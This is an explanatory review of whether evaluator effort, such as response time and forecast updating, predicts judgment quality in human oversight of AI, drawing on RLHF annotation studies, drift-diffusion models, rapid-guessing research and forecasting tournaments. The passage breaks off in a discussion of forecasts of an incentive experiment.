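# Does evaluator effort predict judgment quality in human oversight of AI?

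## What do effort and judgment quality mean, and how can they be compared?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to train, test, correct or approve AI systems. They compare a model's answers, label data, review code that an AI wrote, or approve an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. Here, "evaluator" means anyone who does this work or makes similar judgments elsewhere, such as a forecaster or patent examiner. Organisations that run such work usually log how long each judgment took and how much the evaluator typed, but they seldom record whether the judgment was right.

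An annotator might see a user's question with two answers from a language model, each a few paragraphs long, and click on answer A after eight seconds. The organiser must decide whether to trust that click. Eight seconds is too short to read both answers properly, but it may be enough if answer B goes wrong in its first line. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a new annotation interface, excluded participants who spent less than ten seconds per response, so it would have excluded a person who always worked at this pace. The rule is easy to apply and sounds sensible, but whether it removes bad judgments or merely quick ones is an empirical question.

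### Where the judgments go

Preference annotation means choosing the best of two or more model answers to provide training data. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people judge favourably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

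The reward model usually gives each answer a number. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers A at eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted chances fit the recorded clicks as closely as possible. In the basic version, an eight-second click counts as much as one that took five minutes. Bad clicks are not rare, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

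An oversight pipeline is the whole process of collecting, checking, combining and paying for evaluators' judgments. Preference annotation is one example, and reviewing AI-written code is another. Code review uses different screening and pays higher wages, but teams face much the same choice about how to handle a reviewer who approves every piece of code in eight seconds.

### Effort and the signs of it

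Effort is the attention and work that an evaluator puts into a judgment. Nobody can observe it directly, so organisers use effort signals, which are measures taken as signs of effort. The most common is time on task, the recorded time between seeing an item and submitting a judgment on it, which psychologists call response time. Software can also log activity (clicks, scrolling, searches, documents opened) and count how often an evaluator revised an answer. If the task asks for written reasons, their length is another signal. Organisers can also ask evaluators how hard they tried.

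All of these measures reflect other things besides effort. Response time includes interruptions, and a fluent writer can produce a long comment with little effort. Annotators also work at different speeds, so *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, compares each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. Correcting for text length is hard because annotators may skim long texts.

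When an evaluator reports both having worked hard and having done well, there is reason for caution, because one belief may strengthen the other. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, people invented an advertising slogan under conditions that required either high or low effort. Those who had worked harder rated their own slogans higher (4.84 against 3.95), but 24 independent judges found no reliable difference between the two sets (2.54 against 2.48 on a seven-point scale). The experiment was small, with 35 slogans.

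Effort is also distinct from ability. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 31,854 choices by 25 people in a perceptual comparison task. People's sensitivity to the true difference between the options varied sixfold, and their choices alone cannot show how much of this variation came from attention, effort or acuity. An annotator with a poor record may therefore be trying hard but lack the ability to do the task well.

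In mathematical work, researchers often reduce low effort to the careless response, a judgment given without engaging with the item. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, an annotator treats a fixed share of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Real carelessness also takes other forms, such as reading half of each answer or always clicking on the left. The coin-flip model is still useful because it gives a definite prediction of how carelessness affects the data.

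### Judgment quality and its substitutes

Judgment quality is how close a judgment comes to the truth or, where the truth is unavailable, to a stated substitute such as expert agreement. Forecasting has the clearest measure because the outcome eventually becomes known. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives a useful baseline of 0.25, the score of a forecaster who says 50% every time.

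Published Brier scores use two scales. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no forecast could score from 0 to 2. The simpler formula counts only one of the two outcomes and gives half that score. His ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19, or about 0.095 on the other scale. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to shade their forecasts to suit the scoring system.

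In ordinary labeling work, organisers check evaluators' judgments by mixing in known-answer items, also called gold or golden questions, rather than waiting for events to show who was right. The organisers know the right answers to these items and the evaluators do not. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for such items in preference annotation: the answer should be highly certain, and the item should look like the ordinary ones. In their experiments, these items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the traditional survey technique of inserting an instruction to see who follows it. However, items with a certain answer tend to be easy, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of how well an evaluator judges close calls.

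Most preference annotation has no right answer to check against, because careful people can legitimately want different things. Accuracy then means agreement with other people's choices. In the study by Shi and colleagues, which had 160 participants, a choice counted as accurate if it matched the answer that earlier crowdworkers had preferred. With an ordinary interface, participants' choices matched 61.6% of the time. Some of the remaining 38% was surely error and some was taste, but the figure doesn't show how much of each.

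Agreement with an expert has the same problem. Suppose 95% of careful people, experts included, would pick answer A. A careful annotator then agrees with an expert about 90% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time, so it doesn't take many items to tell them apart. If the split is 60 to 40 instead, the careful annotator agrees with the expert only 52% of the time, and the coin-flipper still 50%. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that, for three of the four real preference datasets it examines, judging one annotator with reasonable confidence takes 100 to 500 inspected items, even on optimistic assumptions. An organisation with that much expert time might as well have the experts do the annotation.

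The same paper proposes checking annotators against themselves by showing some items twice. This removes differences of taste between people, but inconsistent answers can reflect weak preferences as well as carelessness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their preference judgments after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. On the coin-flip model, that rate would fit people who were careful about a third of the time, but it would equally fit careful people with weak preferences. The second explanation seems likelier here, since the project screened out failed attention checks and found that "slightly better" judgments were less consistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator is judging the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful"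 to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

Another substitute is to have somebody rate the judgment, as journal editors rate referees' reports, but raters can reward visible effort itself. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and padded them with the paper's own abstract, repeated summaries and the text of the form's multiple-choice questions. This added nothing of substance but raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They assigned 458 experienced reviewers at random to rate either the original or the padded version. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Ratings for how well the review covered the required aspects rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the coverage had not changed.

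When a study measures quality by the ratings of someone who can see how long the reasons are, part of any link it reports between effort and quality comes from the rater's response to length. Psychologists call the general tendency to take effort as a sign of quality the effort heuristic. The term comes from 2004 experiments by Kruger and colleagues. In one, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken longer. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a 2023 attempt to repeat the work supported the second of the two experiments it tried but not the first, so the tendency may be less general than the name suggests. The padding result comes from a separate randomized trial, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the same bias, that longer answers look more helpful to annotators, among common errors in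 preference data.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

"Do slower judgments tend to be better?" can mean at least three things. It can be a question about whether slower evaluators do better than faster ones, or about whether the same evaluator does better on items they answer slowly than on items they answer quickly. It can also be a causal question about whether giving or requiring more time improves the same person's judgment.

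Whether more time goes with more accuracy can depend on what is compared. In an invented example, Pia spends 10 seconds on easy items and gets 95% right, and 30 seconds on hard items and gets 65% right. Quentin spends 20 seconds on easy items and gets 97% right, and 60 seconds on hard items and gets 75% right. Between the two people, more time goes with more accuracy, since Quentin is both slower and more accurate. Within each person's work, the slower answers are much less accurate because they are to harder items. We can't tell from these numbers what would happen if the organiser made Pia wait before answering. Pia might catch up with Quentin, or Quentin might just know more.

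Studies usually report the link between effort and judgment quality as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.3 between time and accuracy means that differences in time account for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in accuracy. If you picked two evaluators at random, the slower one would be more accurate about six times in ten.

Studies differ on whether slower people are more or less accurate than faster ones. Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, had people judge whether a display held more red or more blue dots. Slower participants were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.57. But Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe the opposite as the general pattern. Faster people tend to be more accurate because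 both speed and accuracy rise with ability, even though each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. The two findings are compatible. In the dot task, people's times differed mainly because some wanted more evidence before answering, and differences in how well they saw the dots hardly affected their speed. Slower people will therefore be more accurate in a group that differs mostly in caution, but the reverse will hold if the main difference is skill. An organiser who relies on a correlation from a different group of evaluators may get its sign wrong.

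Results for single answers are also mixed. According to *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, quick answers are usually more accurate, even after allowing for item difficulty and people's ability, though some datasets show the opposite. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* found that people took longer over the visual puzzles they got right. They also took longer over harder puzzles, and better performers were slower overall, so a raw average of times in that dataset would mix three effects. A long response time can reflect a hard item as well as a careful person. *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) examined 29 datasets from cognitive tasks and found that extra time by the same person did not reliably predict extra accuracy. Response time was typically a weak predictor of whether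 an answer was right.

To test whether spending more time causes better judgments, someone other than the evaluator has to set the time. *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* assigned 400 people to groups with different deadlines, averaging from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, plus a control group with six seconds. Accuracy rose as the deadlines lengthened. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) explains why quicker answers can still be more accurate in ordinary records, where people choose their own time. When an experimenter cuts people off at arbitrary moments, those who had longer know more, but people who choose when to stop do so early when the answer already looks clear, so their quick answers are more often right.

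Judging moving dots under a deadline of a second or two is very different from reading two essays, and studies closer to oversight work seldom isolate the effect of time so cleanly. The new interface that Shi and colleagues tested, which broke each answer into separate claims, raised agreement with the crowd from 61.6% to 66.3% and added 18 seconds per comparison. Because the interface and the time changed together, the study can't show what effect the extra time alone would have had. Better information can also help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotation improved a reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also got guidelines and a description of what the task called for.

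Which comparison matters depends on what the organiser means to do.

| Intended use | What the organiser needs to know | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Give some evaluators more weight, or remove some | Are slower evaluators right more often? | Between people |
| Weight or filter single judgments | Are this evaluator's quick answers wrong more often? | Between items, for one person |
| Pay for effort | Does the extra work that the money brings out improve judgments? | Causal |
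| Set a time budget or a minimum time | Would the same person judge better with more time? | Causal |

Effort only needs to predict judgment quality to be useful for weighting or filtering judgments. If slower evaluators happen to be more knowledgeable, time is a fair guide to whom to trust, even if making the others take longer wouldn't improve their judgments. Paying for effort requires more than prediction because payment changes what people do, and an annotator paid by the minute can take longer without thinking more. A minimum time also changes behavior, so it needs causal evidence that spending more time improves judgments.

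The evidence needed to justify the ten-second rule depends on whether it removes annotators or single clicks. If it removes annotators, the organiser should know how often habitually fast annotators are wrong. If it removes only the eight-second click, the useful evidence is how often that annotator's other very quick clicks were correct on known-answer items of similar difficulty. Even a strong correlation across annotators doesn't show this.

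## Why can extra time mean either care or difficulty?

An evaluator may take a long time because they are checking carefully or because the item is hard, and the log looks the same either way. Psychologists separate the two explanations with the drift-diffusion model, which treats both a person's choice and the time it took as results of a single process.

### Evidence, noise and a threshold

The model describes a choice between two options, one of them correct. The person keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for the correct option raises the total, and evidence for the wrong one lowers it. The evidence at any moment can be misleading, so the total fluctuates but drifts upward on average. The person picks the correct option if the total reaches a threshold at +*a* first, and the wrong one if it reaches −*a* first.

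The drift rate, *v*, is the average gain in evidence per unit of time. It measures how clear the item is to this person, so it is higher for easier items and for more skilled people. The threshold, *a*, is the net evidence the person requires before answering, so it measures caution. Because of the noise, the same person takes different times on equally hard items and gets some of them wrong.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for how often the person errs and how long the decision takes. With the noise fixed at one unit and no initial leaning to either side, they reduce to:

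- accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵃᵛ)
- mean decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. Accuracy depends only on the product of caution and clarity, so an evaluator can make up for an unclear item by being more careful, though this takes more time. The accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with 2*av* in place of the gap between two answers' scores. We therefore can't tell from clicks alone whether the difference between two answers was clear or the annotator was cautious.

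In a hypothetical example, two evaluators of equal skill, one hasty and one cautious, each judge easy and hard items. The time units are arbitrary.

| | Easy item (*v* = 1) | Hard item (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty evaluator (*a* = 1) | 88% correct, 0.76 time units | 73% correct, 0.92 time units |
| Cautious evaluator (*a* = 1.5) | 95% correct, 1.36 time units | 82% correct, 1.91 time units |

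As with Pia and Quentin, the slower person is more accurate, but each person is less accurate on the items they take longer to judge. If both evaluators judge equal numbers of easy and hard items, pooling the four averages gives a correlation of 0.09 between time and accuracy, which looks like no relationship.

The pooled result also depends on who gets which items. An organiser might sensibly send the hard items to the slower, more cautious evaluator and the easy ones to the faster one. The slower evaluator then gets 82% right and the faster one 88%, so working slowly appears to reduce accuracy. If the assignment is reversed, the slower evaluator gets 95% right and the faster one 73%, even though neither has changed how they work.

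### Skill and the price of accuracy

Skill can also make an evaluator both faster and more accurate. An expert who finds the easy item twice as clear as the hasty evaluator does (*v* = 2), and is no more cautious, gets it right 98% of the time, in 0.48 time units. On the hard item, the expert's drift rate is 1, which gives the same accuracy and speed as the hasty evaluator has on easy items. An organiser therefore has to compare people on the same items to tell a skilled evaluator from one with an easy workload.

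An organiser who knows both accuracy and mean time can calculate caution (*a*) and clarity (*v*) separately, because accuracy gives the product *av* and time then gives the ratio *a* / *v*. Stafford et al. (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, argue for using both measures because neither speed nor accuracy alone shows a person's ability. But in most oversight work accuracy is unknown, and evaluators with the same mean time can differ widely in accuracy. An average of 0.92 time units fits the hasty evaluator on hard items, who is right 73% of the time, as well as it fits someone with *a* = 1.2 and *v* = 1.15, who is right 94% of the time.

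The speed-accuracy trade-off arises when one person raises or lowers the threshold on the same kind of item. In this model, more caution always improves accuracy, but each further gain takes more time than the last. On the hard item, going from 73% to 82% correct takes about one extra time unit. Reaching 88% takes 3.05 units in all, and reaching 95% takes 5.43. An item half as clear takes four times as long to judge equally well, because the person has to double the threshold while evidence comes in at half the rate.

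Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, produced both patterns with one laboratory task. Students watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and judged whether the shared motion was to the left or the right. As the experimenters weakened the shared motion, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% and mean time rose from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. In another experiment, they told students to be accurate in some blocks and fast in others. The instruction to be accurate added 120 to 200 milliseconds to median times and zero to six percentage points to accuracy. Slower answers were therefore less accurate when the task got harder, but equally or more accurate when students took more care. To fit these results, the researchers needed to change only the model's drift rate to account for difficulty and only its threshold to account for the instructions.

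They also estimated that taking in the display and pressing a key took about 0.4 seconds of each response, most of the total. The times in annotation logs also include delays that tell us nothing about care or difficulty, such as the time a page takes to load.

### When people choose when to stop

In ordinary work, people stop when they feel sure enough. Statisticians call this optional stopping. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* describes it as deciding both when to respond and what to respond. If all the items are equally clear and the person's threshold doesn't change, quick and slow answers are equally accurate. The hasty evaluator is right on 88% of easy items whether an answer took 0.3 time units or 3, because the evaluator stopped with the same net evidence each time. On the slow items, the extra time went into cancelling out early evidence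 that pointed the wrong way.

By contrast, when a deadline is imposed, more time makes judgments on hard items more accurate. If someone interrupts the evaluator on a hard item and takes whichever side is ahead, the answer is right 69% of the time after one time unit and 84% after four. In *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task*, the effect of the deadline also depended on how clear the motion was.

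Real items are never equally clear, and errors rarely take exactly as long as correct answers. Ratcliff and McKoon attribute slow errors to differences in clarity between items. In their illustration, a person errs on 5% of clear items, which take 400 milliseconds, and on 20% of unclear items, which take 600. Most of the errors come from the unclear items, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers about 490. Errors are usually slower than correct answers when people are trying to be accurate or when the task is hard.

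Fast errors arise when the running total sometimes starts closer to one threshold. A person who already leans towards the wrong option needs little evidence to choose it. Errors tend to be faster than correct answers when people are hurrying or the task is easy. In a third experiment, three quarters of the dot patterns moved in one direction, and the students knew which. They answered faster and more accurately when the dots moved in the common direction, mainly because they started closer to that answer. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is in a similar position, since nearly all of the actions are harmless. Quick approvals would usually be right for that reason alone, and the quickest mistakes would be approvals of the rare harmful action.

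Even when only difficulty varies, a single response time is weak evidence of it. Srivastava and colleagues' variance formula gives the hasty evaluator's times on easy items a standard deviation of 0.58 time units, but that evaluator's average times on easy and hard items differ by only 0.16. An item with no usable evidence takes this evaluator one time unit on average, about 30% longer than an easy one. This makes the weak link between time and accuracy that Domingue and colleagues found less surprising. An organiser could also use their observation that people whose speed varied more from item to item were typically of lower ability.

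Some methods for training reward models treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on a simplified version of the diffusion model.

### Rapid guessing

The cases so far involve people who are trying to answer correctly. Some test-takers instead answer too quickly to have read and worked on the question. Educational researchers call this rapid guessing, and it is the testing equivalent of a careless response. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* explains that researchers assume the chance of a right answer is unrelated to ability when someone guesses this way.

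A modest share of such responses changes the shape of the data. Imagine 1,000 judgments by evaluators with the hasty threshold. They make 200 of these carelessly, all within 0.25 time units, and get half of them right. They judge the other 800 properly, half on easy items and half on hard ones. The model then gives:

| Time taken | Number of judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 291 | 60% |
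| 0.25 to 1 | 476 | 81% |
| 1 to 2 | 181 | 80% |
| Over 2 | 52 | 78% |

Accuracy rises steeply with response time at first, because careless clicks are concentrated at the shortest times, and then falls slowly as hard items make up more of the remaining responses. Adding items that nobody could judge would further lower accuracy at the longest times, while adding a few cautious evaluators would raise it, since they take a long time and answer well. Without the 200 careless responses, accuracy falls gradually across the whole range, from about 81% at the shortest times to 78% at the longest. Whether "slower is better" holds in these data therefore depends on whether the analyst has removed the guesses. Removing every response under 0.25 would also discard 91 proper judgments that are as accurate as any others.

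A real dataset gives some idea of how large the problem can get. In *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023) gave reasoning and science tests to applicants for German medical schools as part of an online training session. The researchers excluded 1,603 of the 4,527 people who completed it because, on at least one of the four tests, they averaged under six seconds per item and got nothing right. The researchers suspect that many of them only wanted to see the items before the real admission test. Including them would have added many fast wrong answers to the data.

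Test researchers need a cutoff to find such answers. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes one rule, which sets the cutoff at 10% of the average time on the item or ten seconds, whichever is lower. For an item that takes a minute on average, the cutoff is six seconds, so a flat ten-second minimum would be stricter.

We can't tell from speed alone why someone guessed. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* identifies time pressure as a common cause of guessing when a test matters to the person taking it, and low motivation when it doesn't. Because guessing can also start partway through a session, Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019), in *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, studied when it began among 401 German schoolchildren working through 36 science items, and how its onset related to their abilities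 and their enjoyment of the task.

Careless answers can also be slow. An annotator may look at a phone for a minute and then click at random, and a minimum response time would not catch that answer. When Ratcliff and McKoon include lapses of attention in their model, they spread them evenly over the whole range of response times.

### Tasks that take longer

Ratcliff and McKoon would apply the model only to decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average and involve a single stage of thought. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, note that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts, some of which fail to produce a decision. Much oversight work takes minutes, and the evidence may not arrive at the steady average rate the model assumes. A reviewer of AI-written code, for example, may learn nothing from forty routine lines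 and then find a serious bug in the next one. Evaluators can also look something up and get information that rereading the original text wouldn't have given them. The rule about needing four times as long for half the clarity therefore doesn't apply to these tasks. Caution, clarity and guessing still affect both time and accuracy in longer tasks, but the model can't be used to estimate the sizes of those effects.

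Educational tests provide some of the missing evidence. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German field test of an OECD survey of adult skills. Participants used a computer to complete reading tasks and problem-solving tasks, such as searching web pages for information that met several criteria. The researchers estimated how time related to success on a given task after allowing for each person's overall skill. The coefficient was −0.61 for reading, meaning that people who answered correctly tended to be faster, and +0.56 for problem solving, where they tended to be slower.

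Their explanation is that practised readers read largely automatically, so a long time suggests trouble, while problem solving requires deliberate steps that take time. Within each type of task, longer times were a better sign (or a less bad one) on harder tasks and a worse sign for more skilled people. An expert who spends a long time on an easy item has probably run into something confusing, whereas a weaker evaluator who spends a long time on a hard one may be working through steps they would have skipped by answering quickly.

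Krämer and colleagues tested this pattern on 2,640 applicants, after exclusions, using items that took just under a minute on average. In ten separate groups solving puzzles made of geometric shapes, faster answers were more likely to be right. The average coefficient was −0.60, close to the figure for reading, although these were reasoning problems. The link reversed for less able people on difficult puzzles, as expected from Goldhammer and colleagues' account. But the type of task did not determine whether the overall link was positive or negative. In the MaRs-IB study, which used much the same kind of visual puzzle, people took longer on the puzzles they got right.

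One review of earlier work includes a numerical reasoning test that people took both at their own pace and under time limits. Slower answers were more often wrong in both versions, even though the time limits lowered accuracy. An organiser who looked only at the link between slow answers and errors might have concluded that people should work faster, but hurrying them would have made the results worse.

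Legal document review is closer to oversight work, and there too, more time goes with better judgments in some jobs and worse judgments in others. In *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011), four law students and four library science students each judged whether documents were relevant to a legal request. They worked on four topics with 100 documents each, and Wang compared their answers with official judgments. The students averaged 29 documents an hour, about two minutes per document, but individual rates ranged from 13 to 83.

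Across all topics, accuracy correlated at 0.39 with documents judged per hour, so faster work seemed somewhat more accurate. The correlation was 0.80 on one topic, −0.50 on another, and about zero on the remaining two. With only eight people per topic, any of these figures could be largely due to chance. The pooled figure probably also reflects how difficult each topic was. The guidelines for one topic included a list of key terms, which everyone said made it the easiest, and seven of the eight people worked fastest on it. Wang concluded that the data did not support a reliable link between speed and accuracy.

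A small number of documents took up much of the time. Most of those that took someone more than ten minutes were long, and the assessors had marked most of them as difficult. Two people also spent a long time on the first document of a topic even though it was short, apparently to familiarize themselves with the topic. In five other cases the document was neither long nor difficult, and Wang could not explain the delay.

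The assessors' difficulty ratings were more informative than their speed. They took longer over the documents they marked "difficult" and were significantly less accurate on them, although their accuracy did not differ between "easy" and "average" documents. Rating difficulty required one extra answer per document.

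## Do forecasters who put in more effort predict better?

Forecasting is the cleanest test of whether effort predicts judgment quality, because every forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. A single outcome is still a noisy measure, since an event correctly given a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore average each person's scores over many questions.

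Much of the evidence comes from one forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability that events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek government debt would happen by a certain date. The winning university team, the Good Judgment Project, recorded how often its forecasters returned to a question and how long they spent on it.

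*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first two years of the tournament, with 743 forecasters and 199 questions. The project paid a flat fee to anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions in a season, whatever their accuracy, so any effort beyond that was voluntary. Forecasters chose their own questions, so the researchers compared each Brier score with other people's scores on the same question to avoid favouring those who picked easy ones. Skill also lasted. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the tournament.

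A negative correlation with the Brier score means that more effort went with better forecasts. The number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with their score at −0.49. If you picked two of these forecasters at random, the one who updated more often would be the more accurate about two times in three. Deliberation time, the tournament's closest measure of time on task, correlated with the score at −0.30. The number of questions a person attempted had no reliable link with accuracy (0.07).

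The researchers then put these three measures into one regression with intelligence, open-mindedness, political knowledge, training and teamwork. The weight on updating shrank only slightly, to −0.45, but the weight on deliberation time shrank to −0.13. Part of the original link between deliberation time and accuracy came from other factors. For example, forecasters whom the project had placed in teams deliberated longer and were also more accurate.

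Forecasters' behavior during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than tests of intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness taken beforehand. Updating and deliberation time together had a multiple correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, compared with 0.31 for the tests. This is only limited support for using effort signals, because most of the correlation comes from updating, which measures more than effort.

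### Updating and later news

A forecast in this tournament stayed in force until the forecaster changed it, and the project scored it every day. Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance when a question opens, and the event eventually happens. Halfway through, the news makes it almost certain, and one of them moves to 95%. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, the person who did nothing scores 0.32 and the person who updated averages 0.16, although they read the original evidence the same way. Coming back to the question took some effort, but the better score came from information that hadn't existed at the start.

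To check whether later news explained why some forecasters were more accurate, Mellers and colleagues scored only the first forecast each person made on a question. The link between updating and accuracy disappeared, but the other links, including the one between deliberation time and accuracy, remained strong. Later news therefore can't explain why people who deliberated longer did better.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined updating more closely. It used data from the same tournament, so it isn't an independent replication, but it covers all four years, 481 questions and 515 people who worked alone. For each person, the researchers measured updating habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on one question couldn't affect both.

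Frequent updaters had no advantage in their first forecasts, but in the last forecasts, a forecaster who updated one standard deviation more often than average scored 0.18 standard deviations better. Frequent updaters also logged in more often and clicked on more links to news stories, which is consistent with them following events.

The pattern was different for update size, where people who made smaller updates were more accurate, especially at the start. The average update moved a forecast by 20 percentage points. Updates one standard deviation smaller than average were associated with first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate and last forecasts that were 0.04 more accurate. People who start close to the right answer have less to correct. Those who made smaller updates also scored higher on tests of reasoning, but they didn't seem to work harder. They logged in less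 often than people who made large updates and clicked on no more news.

Forecasters who make small updates tend to be better, but shrinking everyone's updates would have made the forecasts less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller, and the final scores got worse by up to 4%. Making updates 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%.

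Forecasters sometimes returned to a question and entered the same number again. These confirmations made up 19% of the average person's forecasts. Confirming took effort, but among people who updated equally often and by similar amounts, those who confirmed more were slightly less accurate. An organiser who measured effort by counting every submission would therefore be combining confirmations with real updates, which were associated with higher accuracy.

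Updating more often may also stop helping beyond some point. The average forecaster in the main sample made only two forecasts per question, so they could have reacted to news much more often. The project's "superforecasters", selected from the top 2% each season, made 5.1 per question. Among them, the link between updating frequency and accuracy was much weaker and not statistically significant.

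Most evaluators of AI systems don't get to update their judgments. An annotator who compares two answers sees all the evidence at once and submits one judgment. For that kind of work, the smaller correlation for deliberation time is more relevant than the correlation of −0.49 for updating.

### Effort against track record and consensus

An organiser who knows forecasters' past accuracy can rely on that instead. When Atanasov and colleagues added past accuracy to a model that already included people's updating habits, the model explained 57% of the variation in accuracy, up from 28%. Updating frequency still helped predict accuracy, but its weight fell to less than half of what it had been.

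Before outcomes are known, the organiser can measure how far each person's forecasts are from the consensus, which is the whole group's combined forecast. Being close to the consensus is a good sign because it usually beats most members' own forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared this measure with others on the same 515 forecasters. They again calculated each measure on one half of a person's questions and accuracy on the other half. In the table, a positive number means that higher values of the measure went with larger errors.

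| What the organiser measures | Correlation with error on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past error | 0.74 |
| Distance from the consensus, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Distance from the consensus, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Average size of updates | 0.45 |
| Updates per question | −0.32 |
| Questions attempted | 0.25 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the previous one | 0.03 |

The bottom three rows show the measures that most resemble effort. Updating often is a useful sign of accuracy, but a much weaker one than closeness to the consensus. The first-forecast version of the consensus measure is available as soon as a few people have answered, long before anyone knows the outcome.

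Closeness to the consensus worked here partly because these people forecast alone and couldn't see each other's forecasts. The measure also gives a bad score to someone who is right when the crowd is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that it may do little to find accurate people with unusual views. When they combined the measures, frequent updating still got about a quarter to a third of the weight given to closeness to the consensus.

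Forecasters who attempted more questions were less accurate in this analysis, whereas Mellers and colleagues found almost no link. The samples differ because the earlier study included only people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Mellers and colleagues also found that people who attempted more questions spent less time on each. Someone who answers 150 questions has probably done more work in total than someone who answers 50, but may have put less into each one. The same applies to an annotator who completes many items, so total output is a poor measure of the effort behind a single judgment.

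Self-reports didn't help identify the better forecasters. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were uncorrelated with accuracy, and those who described themselves as more conscientious, a trait that includes being hard-working, did slightly worse (0.13).

### Forecasts made in one sitting

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) avoided the problem of later news by asking people to forecast the results of an experiment that had already finished. In the experiment, nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Different groups got different incentives, such as a payment per 100 points or a donation to charity. The forecasters were 208 academics, 465 students and 762 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw the average scores for three of the groups and predicted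 the averages for the other 15.

This task is much closer to annotation than a geopolitical tournament is, since everyone had the same material and most people finished within half an hour. The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Absolute error, the number of points a forecast missed by, averaged 272 for the online workers and 169 for the academics. Rank-order correlation, which measures how well a forecaster ordered the 15 groups regardless of the exact numbers, averaged about 0.42 for both.

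Online workers who spent more time made smaller absolute errors, up to 25 minutes. Compared with workers who took 5 to 10 minutes, those who finished in under 5 missed by 61 points more, those who took 10 to 15 missed by 34 points less, and those who took 15 to 25 missed by 43 points less. Workers who took more than 25 minutes had no advantage over the 5-to-10-minute group.

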